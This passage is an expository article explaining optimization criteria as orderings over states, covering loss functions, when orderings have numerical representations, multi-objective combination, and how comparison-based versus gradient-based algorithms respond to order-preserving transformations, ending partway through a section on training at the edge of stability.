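# Optimization criteria as orderings over states, and why such an ordering need not be a preference

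## What are states, orderings and optimization criteria?

To optimize something is to make it better by some standard. An engineer optimizes a wing for low drag, and a computer program adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until the model's errors are small. In both cases the system can be in many different states, and the optimization criterion is the standard by which some states count as better than others. Mathematically, the criterion is an ordering, a set of comparisons that determines, for any two states, which one ranks higher or whether they tie.

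People chose the standards for the wing and the program, but nobody chose one for a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl or for bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Both still move toward a narrow range of conditions that an observer can describe as the top of an ordering. Whether saying that the ball or the bacteria "prefer" those conditions is ever more than a figure of speech depends on what orderings and preferences are. The two are easy to confuse because they share most of their mathematics.

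Most of the vocabulary here follows *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) by Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are). In Altair's definition, a system undergoes optimization when its state gets better over time by some criterion. This definition needs an account of what states are, how they change, and what "better" means.

### States and trajectories

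A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. For five particles bouncing around in a box, a state is a list of thirty numbers, with three for each particle's position and three for its velocity. Positions alone are not enough, because two boxes with particles in the same places but moving in different directions will look different a moment later. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in. It may have two members, as with a lamp that is on or off, or infinitely many, and the members need not be numbers.

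An update rule assigns each state a next state. The rule is deterministic if each state has exactly one successor. A state space and a deterministic update rule together form a dynamical system. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *dynamical system* also includes systems that change partly by chance, but Altair considers only deterministic ones.

The sequence of states that a system passes through is its trajectory. Suppose the states are the whole numbers from zero up, and the rule is "halve the number and round down". Starting from 7, the trajectory is 7, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The trajectory never ends, because every state must have a successor. A state that is its own successor, such as 0 here, represents a system that has come to rest. Under a deterministic rule, a state determines all the states after it but not necessarily those before it, since both 6 and 7 lead to 3. When time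 is continuous, the notation changes slightly. ChaosBook's *Go with the flow*, a textbook chapter, uses f^t(x) for the point that a system starting at x reaches after a time t.

Nothing so far makes one state better than another; that takes a criterion. The halving rule drives every number to 0, whether 0 is good, bad or of no interest to anyone.

### Orderings and ties

The notation x ≼ y means that y ranks at least as high as x. Altair uses the curved sign as a reminder that x and y are states, which need not have a numerical size. For example, a room painted blue can rank above the same room painted white. From here on, ≼ is called an ordering if it meets two conditions.

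- **Totality.** For any two states x and y, either x ≼ y or y ≼ x, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If x ≼ y and y ≼ z, then x ≼ z.

Two states tie when both x ≼ y and y ≼ x hold, and y ranks strictly higher when only x ≼ y holds. Ties are also transitive, so tied states form classes, and the classes form a single ranking from lowest to highest. Mathematicians call such a relation a total preorder or a weak order.

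Altair's example is three coin flips, with the criterion that more heads is better. A state here is the full result of the three flips, such as HTH for heads, tails, heads. The eight possible states fall into four classes by number of heads.

| Heads | States in the class | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | HHH | 1 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 3 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 3 |
| 0 (lowest) | TTT | 1 |

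Eight states make 28 different pairs. Six of those pairs are ties, three between states with one head and three between states with two. In the other 22, one state ranks strictly above the other. These 28 comparisons fully define the ordering. Counting the heads in each state and comparing the totals gives the same results as a table of all 28, and is shorter to write down. Altair observes that orderings nearly always come in this compact form, as a procedure that compares any two states.

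The ordering does not depend on how likely each state is. Each of the eight states has probability 1/8 if the coins are fair, but HHT ranks above TTH even if the coins are loaded. Probabilities are necessary only for measuring how much optimization has taken place, which researchers express in bits.

Nothing about the coins singles out this ordering. Someone who cared only about the first flip would sort the same eight states into two classes of four, and someone who wanted tails would reverse the original ordering. There are 545,835 possible orderings of eight states, counting those with ties. Altair therefore treats the criterion as an input to the definition of optimization. For any ordering, one can imagine a process that moves the state higher in it, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude some orderings in advance.

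### Strict rankings and partial orders

A strict ranking, which mathematicians call a total order, is an ordering in which no two different states tie. The ordering of the coins would become strict if we broke its ties alphabetically, placing HHT above HTH and HTH above THH. The result would be a valid ranking, but six of its comparisons would have nothing to do with the number of heads. Ties let a criterion rank states equally when the standard behind it does not distinguish them.

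A partial order need not be total, so it can leave some pairs of states unranked. Suppose one result ranks above another only if it has heads everywhere the other does and at least one more head. HHT then ranks above HTT, but HTT and THH are unranked because each has a head where the other has a tail. This rule leaves nine of the 28 pairs unranked. Counting heads compares all nine. Six are ties, and in the other three, including HTT and THH, the state with two heads ranks higher.

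Calling two states incomparable does not mean they are equally good. Under the coin-by-coin rule, HTT is incomparable with both THT and THH, yet THH ranks above THT. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", THT and THH would have to be equally good. People also find gaps when they compare things that matter to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. That person need not think the two losses equal.

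Altair requires the ordering to be total so that an observer can always tell whether a process that takes a system from one state to another has improved it. If the two states were incomparable, the observer couldn't tell. This requirement limits which criteria qualify. A designer who wants a wing to be both light and strong starts with only a partial order. To make it total, the designer has to decide how much extra weight a given gain in strength is worth, which the two original aims don't specify.

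A total ordering need not have a best state. In *Draft: Inferring minimizers* (2023), Altair compares two orderings of the integers. The usual order has no lowest or highest member, while the ordering by absolute value has 0 as its lowest member and no highest. If smaller absolute values are better, a process can reach the best state, 0. If larger integers are better in the usual order, a process can keep improving forever without reaching a best state.

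### Ranking a state as it stands

An ordering over states is also silent about prospects. Altair illustrates this with a rocket on an invented planet, Dynasys. A robotic mission has collected samples there and loaded them into a rocket programmed to fly to Earth. The criterion is whether the samples are safely on Earth. States in which they are rank at the top, and all other states tie at the bottom. (One could refine this a little by placing the safe arrival of some of the samples between all and none.)

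By this criterion, a rocket standing fuelled on its launch pad ties with a rocket blown to pieces after take-off, because the samples are not on Earth in either state. Most people would say that the first situation is far better, but a criterion ranks a state by what is true in that state, not by whether it is about to turn into a better one.

A state's rank should not depend on where its trajectory finally leads, because then no system could ever move up the ordering. The update rule is deterministic, so all the states along one trajectory lead to the same place and would tie. A rocket that was going to succeed would rank as high on the launch pad as it would after landing. An observer who does not know the full state can still estimate the chance that the rocket will get home, and can call its state on the launch pad promising for that reason, but as Altair points out, this calculation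 already needs a ranking of the outcomes.

A system can therefore spend a long time making no visible progress. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page of terminology from a research group in agent foundations, defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory is going up a given state ordering. The rocket meets that definition only over its whole journey, because its state stays in the bottom class for nearly all of the trip and rises once, at the end.

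It therefore matters when one judges a process. Mateusz Bagiński (2024) notes in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* that one is free to choose this moment, since the ordering does not determine it. If a process has a fixed number of steps, the last step is a natural place to judge it. If it runs forever, one has to combine the ranks of all the states along the way, and an ordering of single states does not specify how.

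### Loss, utility and preference

A loss function is a common way to specify an ordering. It assigns a number to each state, and states with lower numbers rank higher. For the three coins, the loss could be the number of tails, so HHH has a loss of 0 and TTT has a loss of 3. The numbers are used to compare states, and different numbers can produce the same ordering.

A utility function also assigns numbers, but the sizes of the differences between them matter, so uncertain prospects can be compared by their expected value. Consider the choice between HHT for certain and an even chance of HHH or TTT. Ordering the states by number of heads puts HHT below HHH and above TTT, which isn't enough to decide whether to take the gamble, whereas a utility function would be. Altair stresses that an optimization criterion is not a utility function, because it specifies which of two states is better but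 not by how much.

A preference adds something different to an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The formula x ≼ y contains two alternatives but no agent. Turning it into a preference requires adding an agent and some fact about that agent that makes these comparisons the agent's own.

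The axioms of an ordering do not determine whether it is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists "better than", "equally as good as" and "at least as good as" as the common core of the logic of preference, and the same relations order the coins. According to the encyclopedia, the logical properties of these relations do not seem to change when what counts as better matches no individual person's wishes. A gambler who wins a dollar for each head and a teacher who sorts the eight results by number of heads for a worksheet would use the same 28 comparisons. The gambler cares how the coins land and the teacher may not, but the ordering alone does not show which of them wrote it down.

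Common usage blurs the difference between an ordering and a preference. Mathematicians sometimes call any total preorder a "preference relation", even when no agent is involved, and LessWrong's *Optimization*, a wiki page on the forum where much of this work appeared, attributes to natural selection an "implicit preference" for better replicators. Altair avoids the word "preference" for optimization in general because it suggests an agent that represents the preference in its mind. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* allows readers to think of a state ordering as a preference ordering, but warns that the system may contain "no one" to say what is better or worse. Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether a preference has to be a mental state. An ordering is a set of comparisons, and a ball, a computer program and a person can all move to states that rank higher in an ordering.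 What must be added to the comparisons to make them somebody's preference?

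## How does a loss function rank states?

A loss function L assigns a real number to each state, and state x ranks at least as high as state y exactly when L(x) ≤ L(y). This is written y ≼ x, with x and y in the opposite order from the inequality between their losses. This ordering is the induced ranking of L.

An induced ranking is always total and transitive, because ≤ is total and transitive on the real numbers. For any states x and y, either L(x) ≤ L(y) or L(y) ≤ L(x), so the ranking is total. It is transitive because if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then L(x) ≤ L(y) and L(y) ≤ L(z), so L(x) ≤ L(z) and x ranks at least as high as z. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the same proof for functions where higher numbers are better. The proof doesn't depend on what the numbers mean, so numbers assigned to states at random would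 also induce an ordering.

Suppose someone is looking for a number whose square is 2 and uses the loss function L(x) = (x² − 2)². The loss is 0 when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. Here are five candidates, from best to worst.

| x | x² − 2 | L(x) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.04 | 0.0016 | 1st |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 2nd |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3rd |
| 0 | −2 | 4 | tied for last |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | tied for last |

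The states 0 and 2 tie because their squares, 0 and 4, are equally far from the target. But 2 is much closer than 0 to √2 (about 1.414), so a loss function that measured the distance from x to √2 would rank 2 above 0 and keep the rest of the table in the same order. Both loss functions have √2 as their best state among positive numbers, so two loss functions can share a best state and still rank other states differently.

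### Level sets

A level set contains all the states that have a given loss, so it is one of the classes of tied states. A sub-level set contains all the states whose loss is at or below a given value. If x can be any real number, the level set of L for a loss of 4 is {−2, 0, 2}, and the one for a loss of 1 is {−√3, −1, 1, √3}. The sub-level set for a loss of 4 is the interval from −2 to 2. For a loss of 1, it shrinks to two intervals, from −√3 to −1 and from 1 to √3. For a loss of 0, it contains only −√2 and √2.

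Sub-level sets nest inside one another, like the areas inside the contour lines on a map of a valley. This nesting alone determines the ranking, because x ranks at least as high as y exactly when every sub-level set that contains y also contains x. Someone could erase the heights printed on the contour lines and still compare any two points, as long as they knew which side of each line was downhill.

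*A Ranking Approach to Global Optimization* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2016) presents a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function f with as few evaluations as possible. The method learns how f ranks states, because a function can vary wildly and still have a simple ranking, which is then easier to learn than the function itself. The paper defines the "induced ranking rule" of f as a function of two states that returns +1 if the first has the higher value, −1 if it has the lower value and 0 if the values are equal. For a loss function, the signs swap.

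The loss function 1/|ln x|, defined for x between 0 and 1/2 with a loss of 0 at x = 0, always rises as x rises, so it ranks states exactly as the loss function x does. The ranking is the same even though 1/|ln x| is extremely steep near its minimum, with a value of about 0.14 at x = 0.001 and still about 0.07 at x = 0.000001. Similarly, (x² − 3x + 1)⁹, a polynomial of degree 18, ranks states the same way as the quadratic x² − 3x.

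### When two loss functions give the same ranking

In both examples, one function is a strictly increasing transformation of the other. In general, two functions f and g give the same ranking exactly when there is a strictly increasing function ψ such that g(x) = ψ(f(x)) for every state x.

If g(x) = ψ(f(x)) for a strictly increasing ψ, then f and g rank states the same way, because ψ keeps smaller values smaller and equal values equal. Conversely, if f and g rank states the same way, we can define ψ by sending each value f(x) to g(x). Each value of f is sent to only one value of g, because states with equal values of f tie and so have equal values of g. ψ is strictly increasing because if f(x) < f(y), then x ranks strictly above y, so g(x) < g(y).

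*Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes Invariant to Rank, Translation* (Liefooghe and Verel, 2026) gives two loss functions on the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first has the values 4.0, 1.0, 9.0 and 3.0, and the second has 3.6, 2.9, 3.7 and 3.1. No obvious formula connects them, but both rank 01 first, then 11, 00 and 10. The required ψ is the table that sends 1.0 to 2.9, 3.0 to 3.1, 4.0 to 3.6 and 9.0 to 3.7.

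Malherbe and Vayatis prove a version of the theorem for functions on a closed, bounded and convex region of space. One of the two functions, h, must be continuous, but the other, f, may be discontinuous. Their proof uses the volume M(x) of the set of states that rank strictly below x. If one state ranks above another, the continuity of h guarantees a region of intermediate states with positive volume, so the higher state has the larger M. M therefore gives the same ranking as f and h, and each of them is a strictly increasing function of M. Inverting the function that gives f recovers M from f, and applying the other function to M then gives h.

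The argument through volumes needs the continuity condition, but the lookup table does not. Malherbe and Vayatis also state that ψ is strictly increasing on the whole real line, which is slightly too strong. Let x run from 0 to 1, let h(x) = x, and let f(x) be x for x ≤ 1/2 and x + 1 for x > 1/2. The two functions rank the points identically, but f never takes the value 1. A strictly increasing ψ that maps f(x) to h(x) would need a value at 1 that is greater than 1/2 but smaller than every number above 1/2, and no such number exists. Glasmachers (2017), in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy*, avoids the problem by defining the transformation only on the values that f takes.

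Glasmachers also uses volume to choose one standard loss function for each ranking, namely the volume of the set of states that are better than x. In a plane where states rank by their closeness to a central point, this standard loss is πr² at distance r, whichever loss function one started with. For L(x) = (x² − 2)², the volume is a length. The states better than 1.4 have a total length of about 0.06, those better than 1.5 about 0.35, those better than 1 about 1.46, and those better than 0 or 2 exactly 4. (The method ignores differences confined to sets of zero volume.)

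Order-preserving transformations are common in practice. *Two Criteria for Performance Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (Jing, Liu and Liu, 2024) mentions temperature, where the coldest place is the same in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin, and statisticians' habit of maximizing the log-likelihood instead of the likelihood. The paper also shows that two functions rank states the same way exactly when they have the same best states in every subset of the states. The loss functions L and distance from √2 have different best states in the subset {0, 2}, so their rankings differ, even though they agree on the best positive number.

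Such transformations do not preserve the sizes of improvements. Jing and colleagues discuss a published measure of progress that divides the gap to the best possible loss after a step by the gap before it. For a step from 1.5 to 1.4, the gap under L falls from 0.0625 to 0.0016, a reduction of about 97%. Under the square root of L, which gives the same ranking, it falls from 0.25 to 0.04, a reduction of 84%. The ranking shows only that 1.4 is better than 1.5. Some optimization algorithms use only such comparisons, while others also use the loss values.

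### Which orderings have a loss function?

Every loss function induces an ordering, and on a finite set of states, every ordering comes from some loss function. One such function assigns a loss of 1 to all the top-ranked states, 2 to the top-ranked states among the remainder, and so on until no states are left. For the three coins ranked by heads, this gives HHH a loss of 1 and TTT a loss of 4, which is the number of tails plus one.

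The answer is the same for countable sets, such as the whole numbers or the fractions, whose members can be put in a list, even if the list is endless. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves this by going down the list and assigning each state a loss. A state that ties with an earlier one gets the same loss. A state that ranks above all the earlier ones gets a lower loss than any of them, and a state that ranks below them all gets a higher one. Any other state falls between two earlier ones and gets a loss between theirs. A fraction lies between any two different numbers, so such a loss always exists and no earlier loss needs to change.

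Some orderings can be represented only by a loss function that takes fractional values. An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein ranks the positive whole numbers so that every even number is above every odd number, and larger numbers are above smaller ones of the same kind. Infinitely many odd numbers then rank between 1 and 2, so no loss function with only whole-number values can represent the ordering, because only finitely many whole numbers lie between the loss of 1 and the loss of 2. A loss of 1/n for odd n and −n for even n represents it.

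Some orderings of larger sets cannot be represented by any loss function. The standard example, which Osborne and Rubinstein credit to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1954, is the lexicographic order on the plane. It works like alphabetical order. The point with the larger first coordinate ranks higher, and the second coordinate matters only when the first coordinates are equal. So (3, 0) ranks above (2, 100), which ranks above (2, 99). The ordering is total and transitive, and no two points tie.

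The lexicographic ordering ranks pairs of real numbers by their first number, with larger numbers ranked higher, and uses the second number only to break ties. Suppose it has a loss function L. For every real number a, the point (a, 1) ranks above (a, 0), so L(a, 1) < L(a, 0), and there is an interval between these two losses. If b is larger than a, then (b, 0) ranks above (a, 1), so L(b, 0) < L(a, 1), and the whole interval for b lies below the whole interval for a. The intervals for different real numbers therefore never overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so every real number could be matched with a different fraction. But the fractions are countable, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are not, so L cannot exist.

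The proof uses only two values of the second coordinate, and Dean's lecture notes, *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (2015), give the example in that smaller form. Fishburn uses a single dimension, ranking the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and breaking the tie between x and −x in favour of the positive one. The same problem arises if ties in L(x) = (x² − 2)² are broken by ranking positive numbers above negative ones. Each positive level of loss then splits into two classes that must be assigned different numbers, and because there are uncountably many levels, no loss function can represent the resulting ordering. Breaking ties alphabetically did not cause this problem for the eight coin results.

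An ordering has a loss function exactly when it meets Debreu's condition. As Dean states it, the condition requires a countable set Z of states such that, whenever x ranks strictly above y, some member of Z ranks no higher than x and no lower than y. (The member may be x or y itself.) We can construct a loss function from such a set by listing its members as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Each zₙ adds 1/2ⁿ to the loss of x if it ranks at least as high as x, and another 1/2ⁿ if it ranks strictly higher. The total is never more than 2, and no zₙ adds less to the loss of a lower-ranked state than to that of a higher-ranked one. If x ranks strictly above y, the member of Z between them adds more to the loss of y than to the loss of x, so y has the greater total loss.

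Conversely, any ordering with a loss function meets the condition. There are countably many intervals with fractions as endpoints, and for each we can choose one state whose loss lies in it, if there is one. The chosen states separate every pair of states except pairs whose losses have a gap between them containing no other state's loss. Each such gap contains a different fraction, so there are only countably many gaps, and we can add a state from the edge of each. The lexicographic order fails the condition because every vertical line in the plane would need its own member of Z, and there are uncountably many lines.

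In ordinary space, continuity guarantees Debreu's condition. An ordering is continuous if, whenever x ranks strictly above y, all states close enough to x rank above all states close enough to y. The lexicographic order is not continuous, because (0, 1) ranks above (0, 0), but moving (0, 0) to the right by any amount, however small, puts it above (0, 1). Dean states Debreu's theorem that every continuous ordering of ordinary space has a continuous numerical representation.

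Defining an optimization criterion as an ordering covers more cases than defining it as a loss function. The difference disappears on a computer, which has only finitely many states because it stores each number with a limited number of digits.

### Choosing one ordering out of many

A finite set of states has infinitely many loss functions but only finitely many rankings, which Liefooghe and Verel count. The number of rankings of N states with given class sizes is N! (the number of ways to arrange N states in a row) divided by the number of ways to rearrange the states within each class. The coin ordering has classes of 1, 3, 3 and 1, so there are 8!/(1! × 3! × 3! × 1!) = 1,120 rankings of eight states with the same pattern of sizes. Adding the counts for all possible patterns gives the total number of rankings of N states.

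| States | Rankings without ties | All rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 75 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 |
| 16 | about 21 trillion | about 5.3 quadrillion |

A short formula such as "count the tails" picks out one of these rankings, and it is no longer for twenty coins than for three. Twenty coins have 1,048,576 states and about 550 billion pairs of states. These states can be ordered in so many ways that any method of writing the orderings down would need more than 19 million binary digits for a typical one. People who specify a criterion by a short formula are therefore choosing from a tiny and unusually regular subset of the possible orderings.

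The formula also ranks states that its author may never have compared. Someone who wrote (x² − 2)² to find √2 probably had no opinion about whether 0 is as good as 2, but the formula ranks them equally because both have a loss of 4. This is one way an induced ranking can differ from its author's preferences, even when the author chose the formula freely and for a good reason.

### Several objectives

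Return to the wing, and suppose that an engineer scores three designs on two losses, their weight and how far they bend under load.

| Design | Weight | Bending | Weight + bending | Weight + 2 × bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| B | 14 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 7 | 22 | 29 |

Each column of scores gives a complete ranking on its own. A cautious way to combine the two rankings is to rank one design at least as high as another only if it is no worse on either score. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the unanimity rule. Like the coin-by-coin rule, it gives only a partial order. A and B both rank above C, but they are not ranked against each other because A is lighter and B is stiffer.

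A weighted sum multiplies each score by a positive number and adds the results. This gives a single loss, so A and B can now be ranked against each other. A wins with equal weights, B wins if bending counts double, and they tie at a weight of 4/3 on bending. C always comes last because it is worse than A and B on both scores, which makes its sum larger for any positive weights. The weighted sum therefore keeps every ranking on which the two scores agree and adds one where they disagree.

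Every partial order can in principle be extended to a strict ranking that keeps all its comparisons, a 1930 theorem of Edward Szpilrajn that Fishburn proves. If the set of states is countable, a loss function can represent the extended ranking. But one can't recover the original partial order from the loss values alone. A lower loss for A than for B may mean that A was better by the original standard, or only that the extension had to put one of them first.

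A weighted sum also depends on the size of each loss as well as the separate rankings. Suppose the engineer measures bending by its square, so that 6, 3 and 7 become 36, 9 and 49. The ranking by bending stays the same, but with equal weights A now totals 46 and B totals 23, so B wins where A won before. An order-preserving transformation of the whole loss changes no comparisons, but applying one to a single term of a sum can reverse them, because the sum trades amounts of one loss against amounts of another.

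Rankings can be combined without weights, but the methods for doing so have their own problems. Majority voting among three criteria, for example, can produce a cycle. If the first criterion ranks three options a, b, c, the second b, c, a and the third c, a, b, then two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. No loss function can reproduce these comparisons, since L(a) < L(b) < L(c) < L(a) would make L(a) less than itself.

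Lexicographic priority avoids a circular ranking by using the second criterion only to break ties in the first. On a finite set, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows and 50 columns, and a visitor who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. With rows numbered from the screen and columns from the left, a suitable loss is the column number minus 50 times the row number. Moving back one row lowers the loss by 50, while moving across a row raises it by at most 49. On the whole plane, no weight is large enough, because differences in the second coordinate can be arbitrarily large and differences in the first can be arbitrarily small.

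A weighted sum cannot represent every ranking, even on a finite set. Osborne and Rubinstein consider someone choosing a flat by its number of rooms and its floor. This person prefers 5 rooms on floor 12 to 4 rooms on floor 20, 4 rooms on floor 5 to 2 rooms on floor 12, and 2 rooms on floor 20 to 5 rooms on floor 5. These three comparisons fit into a complete ranking in which more rooms and higher floors are always better, so some loss function represents them. Suppose the loss were a sum of one number for the rooms and another for the floor. The total loss of the three preferred flats would then be the sum of the numbers for 5, 4 and 2 rooms and for floors 12, 5 and 20. The three rejected flats have the same room counts and floors in different combinations, so their total would be the same. But the preferred flats should have a lower total, because each should have a lower loss than the flat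 it is preferred to. No choice of weights can therefore make a weighted sum represent this ranking.

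## Do optimization algorithms follow the ranking alone?

Two loss functions that rank all states identically can still lead the same algorithm to different states. Some algorithms only compare the losses of two states, so they behave the same way under every order-preserving transformation of the loss. Others use the size of the difference between two losses, or the slope of the loss function at the current state, and such a transformation can change both.

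### Algorithms that only compare losses

The (1+1) evolution strategy, a simple random search from 1973, keeps one current state m and a step size σ. In the version that Glasmachers analyses, each round goes as follows.

1. Draw a random number z from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve centred on 0) and form the candidate x = m + σz. If states have several coordinates, draw one number for each.
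2. If L(x) ≤ L(m), make x the current state and increase σ by a fixed factor.
3. Otherwise, keep m and reduce σ by a smaller fixed factor.

The two factors usually balance when one candidate in five succeeds, so the step size grows when more succeed and shrinks when fewer do.

With L(x) = (x² − 2)² again, suppose the search starts at m = 1 with σ = 0.5. If the first draw is z = 0.8, the candidate is 1.4. Its loss of 0.0016 is below the current loss of 1, so the search moves to 1.4. If a success multiplies σ by 1.5, σ becomes 0.75. If the next draw is z = −0.4, the candidate is 1.1. Its loss of 0.6241 is above 0.0016, so the search stays at 1.4 and σ shrinks to about 0.68.

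If we replace L with its cube or its square root, the losses at 1.4 and 1.1 change, but 1.4 still has a lower loss than 1, and 1.1 still has a higher loss than 1.4. The loss affects the search only through these comparisons, so the same random draws give the same m and σ after the first round, and therefore after every later round.

Liefooghe and Verel call an algorithm rank-invariant if, given the same random numbers, it visits the same sequence of states for any two loss functions with the same ranking. Hill climbing is rank-invariant if it always moves to the best neighbouring state and breaks ties at random. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-Based Step-Size Adaptive Randomized Search* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) proves the invariance for a broad family of methods that generate several candidates at once, sort them by loss and use only the sorted order to choose the next state and step size.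 These methods can run without a loss function if a person compares the candidates. Errors in the loss affect them only by reversing a comparison.

Comparisons carry less information than loss values, which can make a search slower. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) studies how many guesses an algorithm needs to find a hidden string of n binary digits. In one problem, the positions are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a guess scores the total value of the positions it gets right. An algorithm that knows what each position is worth can work out the whole string from one score. If it doesn't know which position has which value, about log₂ n guesses are enough. But an algorithm that learns only how its guesses rank needs a number of guesses proportional to n, even if it knows the values. The most valuable position where two guesses differ outweighs all the less valuable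 ones combined, so it alone decides which guess ranks higher. Each new guess therefore reveals at most one new digit.

Having only the ranking does not always slow an algorithm down as much. Doerr and Winzen show that when every position is worth the same, as in two-colour Mastermind, the number of guesses grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of positions, whether the algorithm learns the scores or only their ranking.

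### Algorithms that use differences and slopes

Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse state, which helps it leave a state whose neighbours are all worse. It always accepts an improvement. In the usual version, it accepts a candidate whose loss is higher by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Liefooghe and Verel point out that this makes the algorithm depend on the loss values themselves.

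Suppose the current state is 1, the candidate is 0 and the temperature T is 1. Under L, the loss would rise from 1 to 4, so the probability of acceptance is e^(−3), or about 5%. Under the square root of L, the loss would rise from 1 to 2, and the probability is about 37%. Under L³, it would rise from 1 to 64, and the probability is about 4 in 10²⁸. Changing the temperature can compensate for multiplying the loss by a constant, but not for taking its cube or square root, because those change some differences by a larger factor than others.

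Gradient descent, the basis of most neural network training, uses the slope of the loss L. It moves from x to x − ηL′(x), where L′ is the derivative and η is the step size. For states with several coordinates, the gradient ∇L, which lists the slope along each coordinate, replaces the derivative.

By the chain rule, the derivative of ψ(L(x)) is ψ′(L(x)) × L′(x). If ψ is strictly increasing and differentiable, ψ′ is never negative. Where ψ′(L(x)) is positive, replacing L with ψ(L) keeps the step's direction and multiplies its length by that factor. Here is one step from x = 1 with η = 0.05.

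| Loss function | Slope at 1 | Next state | L at the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −4 | 1.2 | 0.3136 |
| L³ | −12 | 1.6 | 0.3136 |
| √L | −2 | 1.1 | 0.6241 |

All three functions rank states identically and all three steps go to the right, but they end in different places. (The states 1.2 and 1.6 tie, as 0 and 2 do.)

The later steps differ even more. Under L, gradient descent comes within 0.01 of √2 on its fourth step. Under L³, it takes more than 150,000 steps to get that close, because the slope of L³ almost vanishes near the minimum. Under √L, which equals |x² − 2|, the magnitude of the slope stays near 2.8 as x approaches √2, so the search keeps jumping from one side of √2 to the other.

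A transformation can also make a step worsen the state instead of improving it. With η = 0.1, a step from 1 leads to 1.4 under L but to 2.2 under L³, and both functions rank 2.2 below the starting point.

Loshchilov (2015), in *LM-CMA*, also notes that minimizing f or f³ is the same task for comparison-based methods but not for gradient-based ones. The difference comes from the length of the gradient steps. The direction of steepest descent is perpendicular to the level set, so the ranking determines it wherever the gradient is not zero. If the steps were infinitely small, gradient descent would follow the same path, called the gradient flow, under L and L³, but at different speeds.

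Gradient descent never leaves x = 0 because the gradient L′ is zero there, even though every nearby state ranks higher. The (1+1) evolution strategy leaves 0 as soon as it draws a candidate between −2 and 2.

### Averages

Most losses in machine learning are averages over many examples. Suppose model A makes errors of 1 and 5 on two examples, and model B makes errors of 3 and 4.

| Model | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mean error | Mean squared error |
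|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

These errors are never negative, so squaring them preserves their order. A is better on the first example and B is better on the second, with or without squaring. But A has the lower mean error, while B has the lower mean squared error.

Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large errors more weight. This changes how the models rank, just as squaring one term of the engineer's weighted sum changed which wing design ranked first, so it affects comparison-based algorithms too. An evolution strategy would accept a move from model B to model A under mean error but reject it under mean squared error.

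Averaging can also fail when measurements of the loss are noisy. The usual remedy is to measure each state K times and compare the averages. Morinaga and Akimoto (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search*, study this remedy for a family of noise distributions with a parameter α between 0 and 2. The normal distribution has α = 2, and smaller values of α make extreme values more common. The spread of an average of K measurements is K^(1/α − 1) times the spread of a single one. Averaging 50 measurements therefore divides the spread by about seven for normal noise, leaves it unchanged at α = 1, and multiplies it by 50 at α = 1/2. In the last case, the average is more likely than a single measurement to rank two states wrongly.

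Morinaga and Akimoto propose sign averaging instead. The method takes pairs of measurements, one from each of two states, and records only which measurement is lower. The state that is lower in more pairs ranks higher. If one state has a 60% chance of being lower in each pair and the other 40%, their bound guarantees at least a 95% probability of ranking them correctly with 150 pairs. In tests with an evolution strategy on problems with 20 coordinates, sign averaging improved the search even under noise where ordinary averaging failed.

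An order-preserving transformation of the measurements cannot affect sign averaging, because it leaves every comparison unchanged. But the method recovers the order of the states' median losses instead of their mean losses, and the proof requires the median of the difference between two noisy losses to equal the difference between their medians. Symmetric noise meets this condition. Models A and B would tie, with one win each. With a limited number of measurements, the comparisons can also form a cycle, as majority votes can. Morinaga and Akimoto then rank each state by how many of the others appear to beat it.

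### Training at the edge of stability

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, its state is the current setting of all the weights. The training loss is an average over examples, and training changes the weights in finite steps to lower it. Each step follows the slope downhill, but a step that is too long can overshoot and raise the loss.

Whether a step is too long depends on the curvature of the loss. For the loss ½ax², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa at each step. If the curvature a is below 2/η, x approaches the minimum at 0. If a is above 2/η, each step lands on the opposite side of 0 and farther away. The curvature of L at √2 is 16, so gradient descent can settle there only if η is below 2/16, or 0.125. With η = 0.13, a run from x = 1 ends up alternating indefinitely between about 1.25 and 1.53, with losses of 0.18 and 0.12,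 so every second step moves to a worse state.

The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Standard theory guarantees that a gradient descent step with step size η lowers the loss if the sharpness stays below 2/η along the step.

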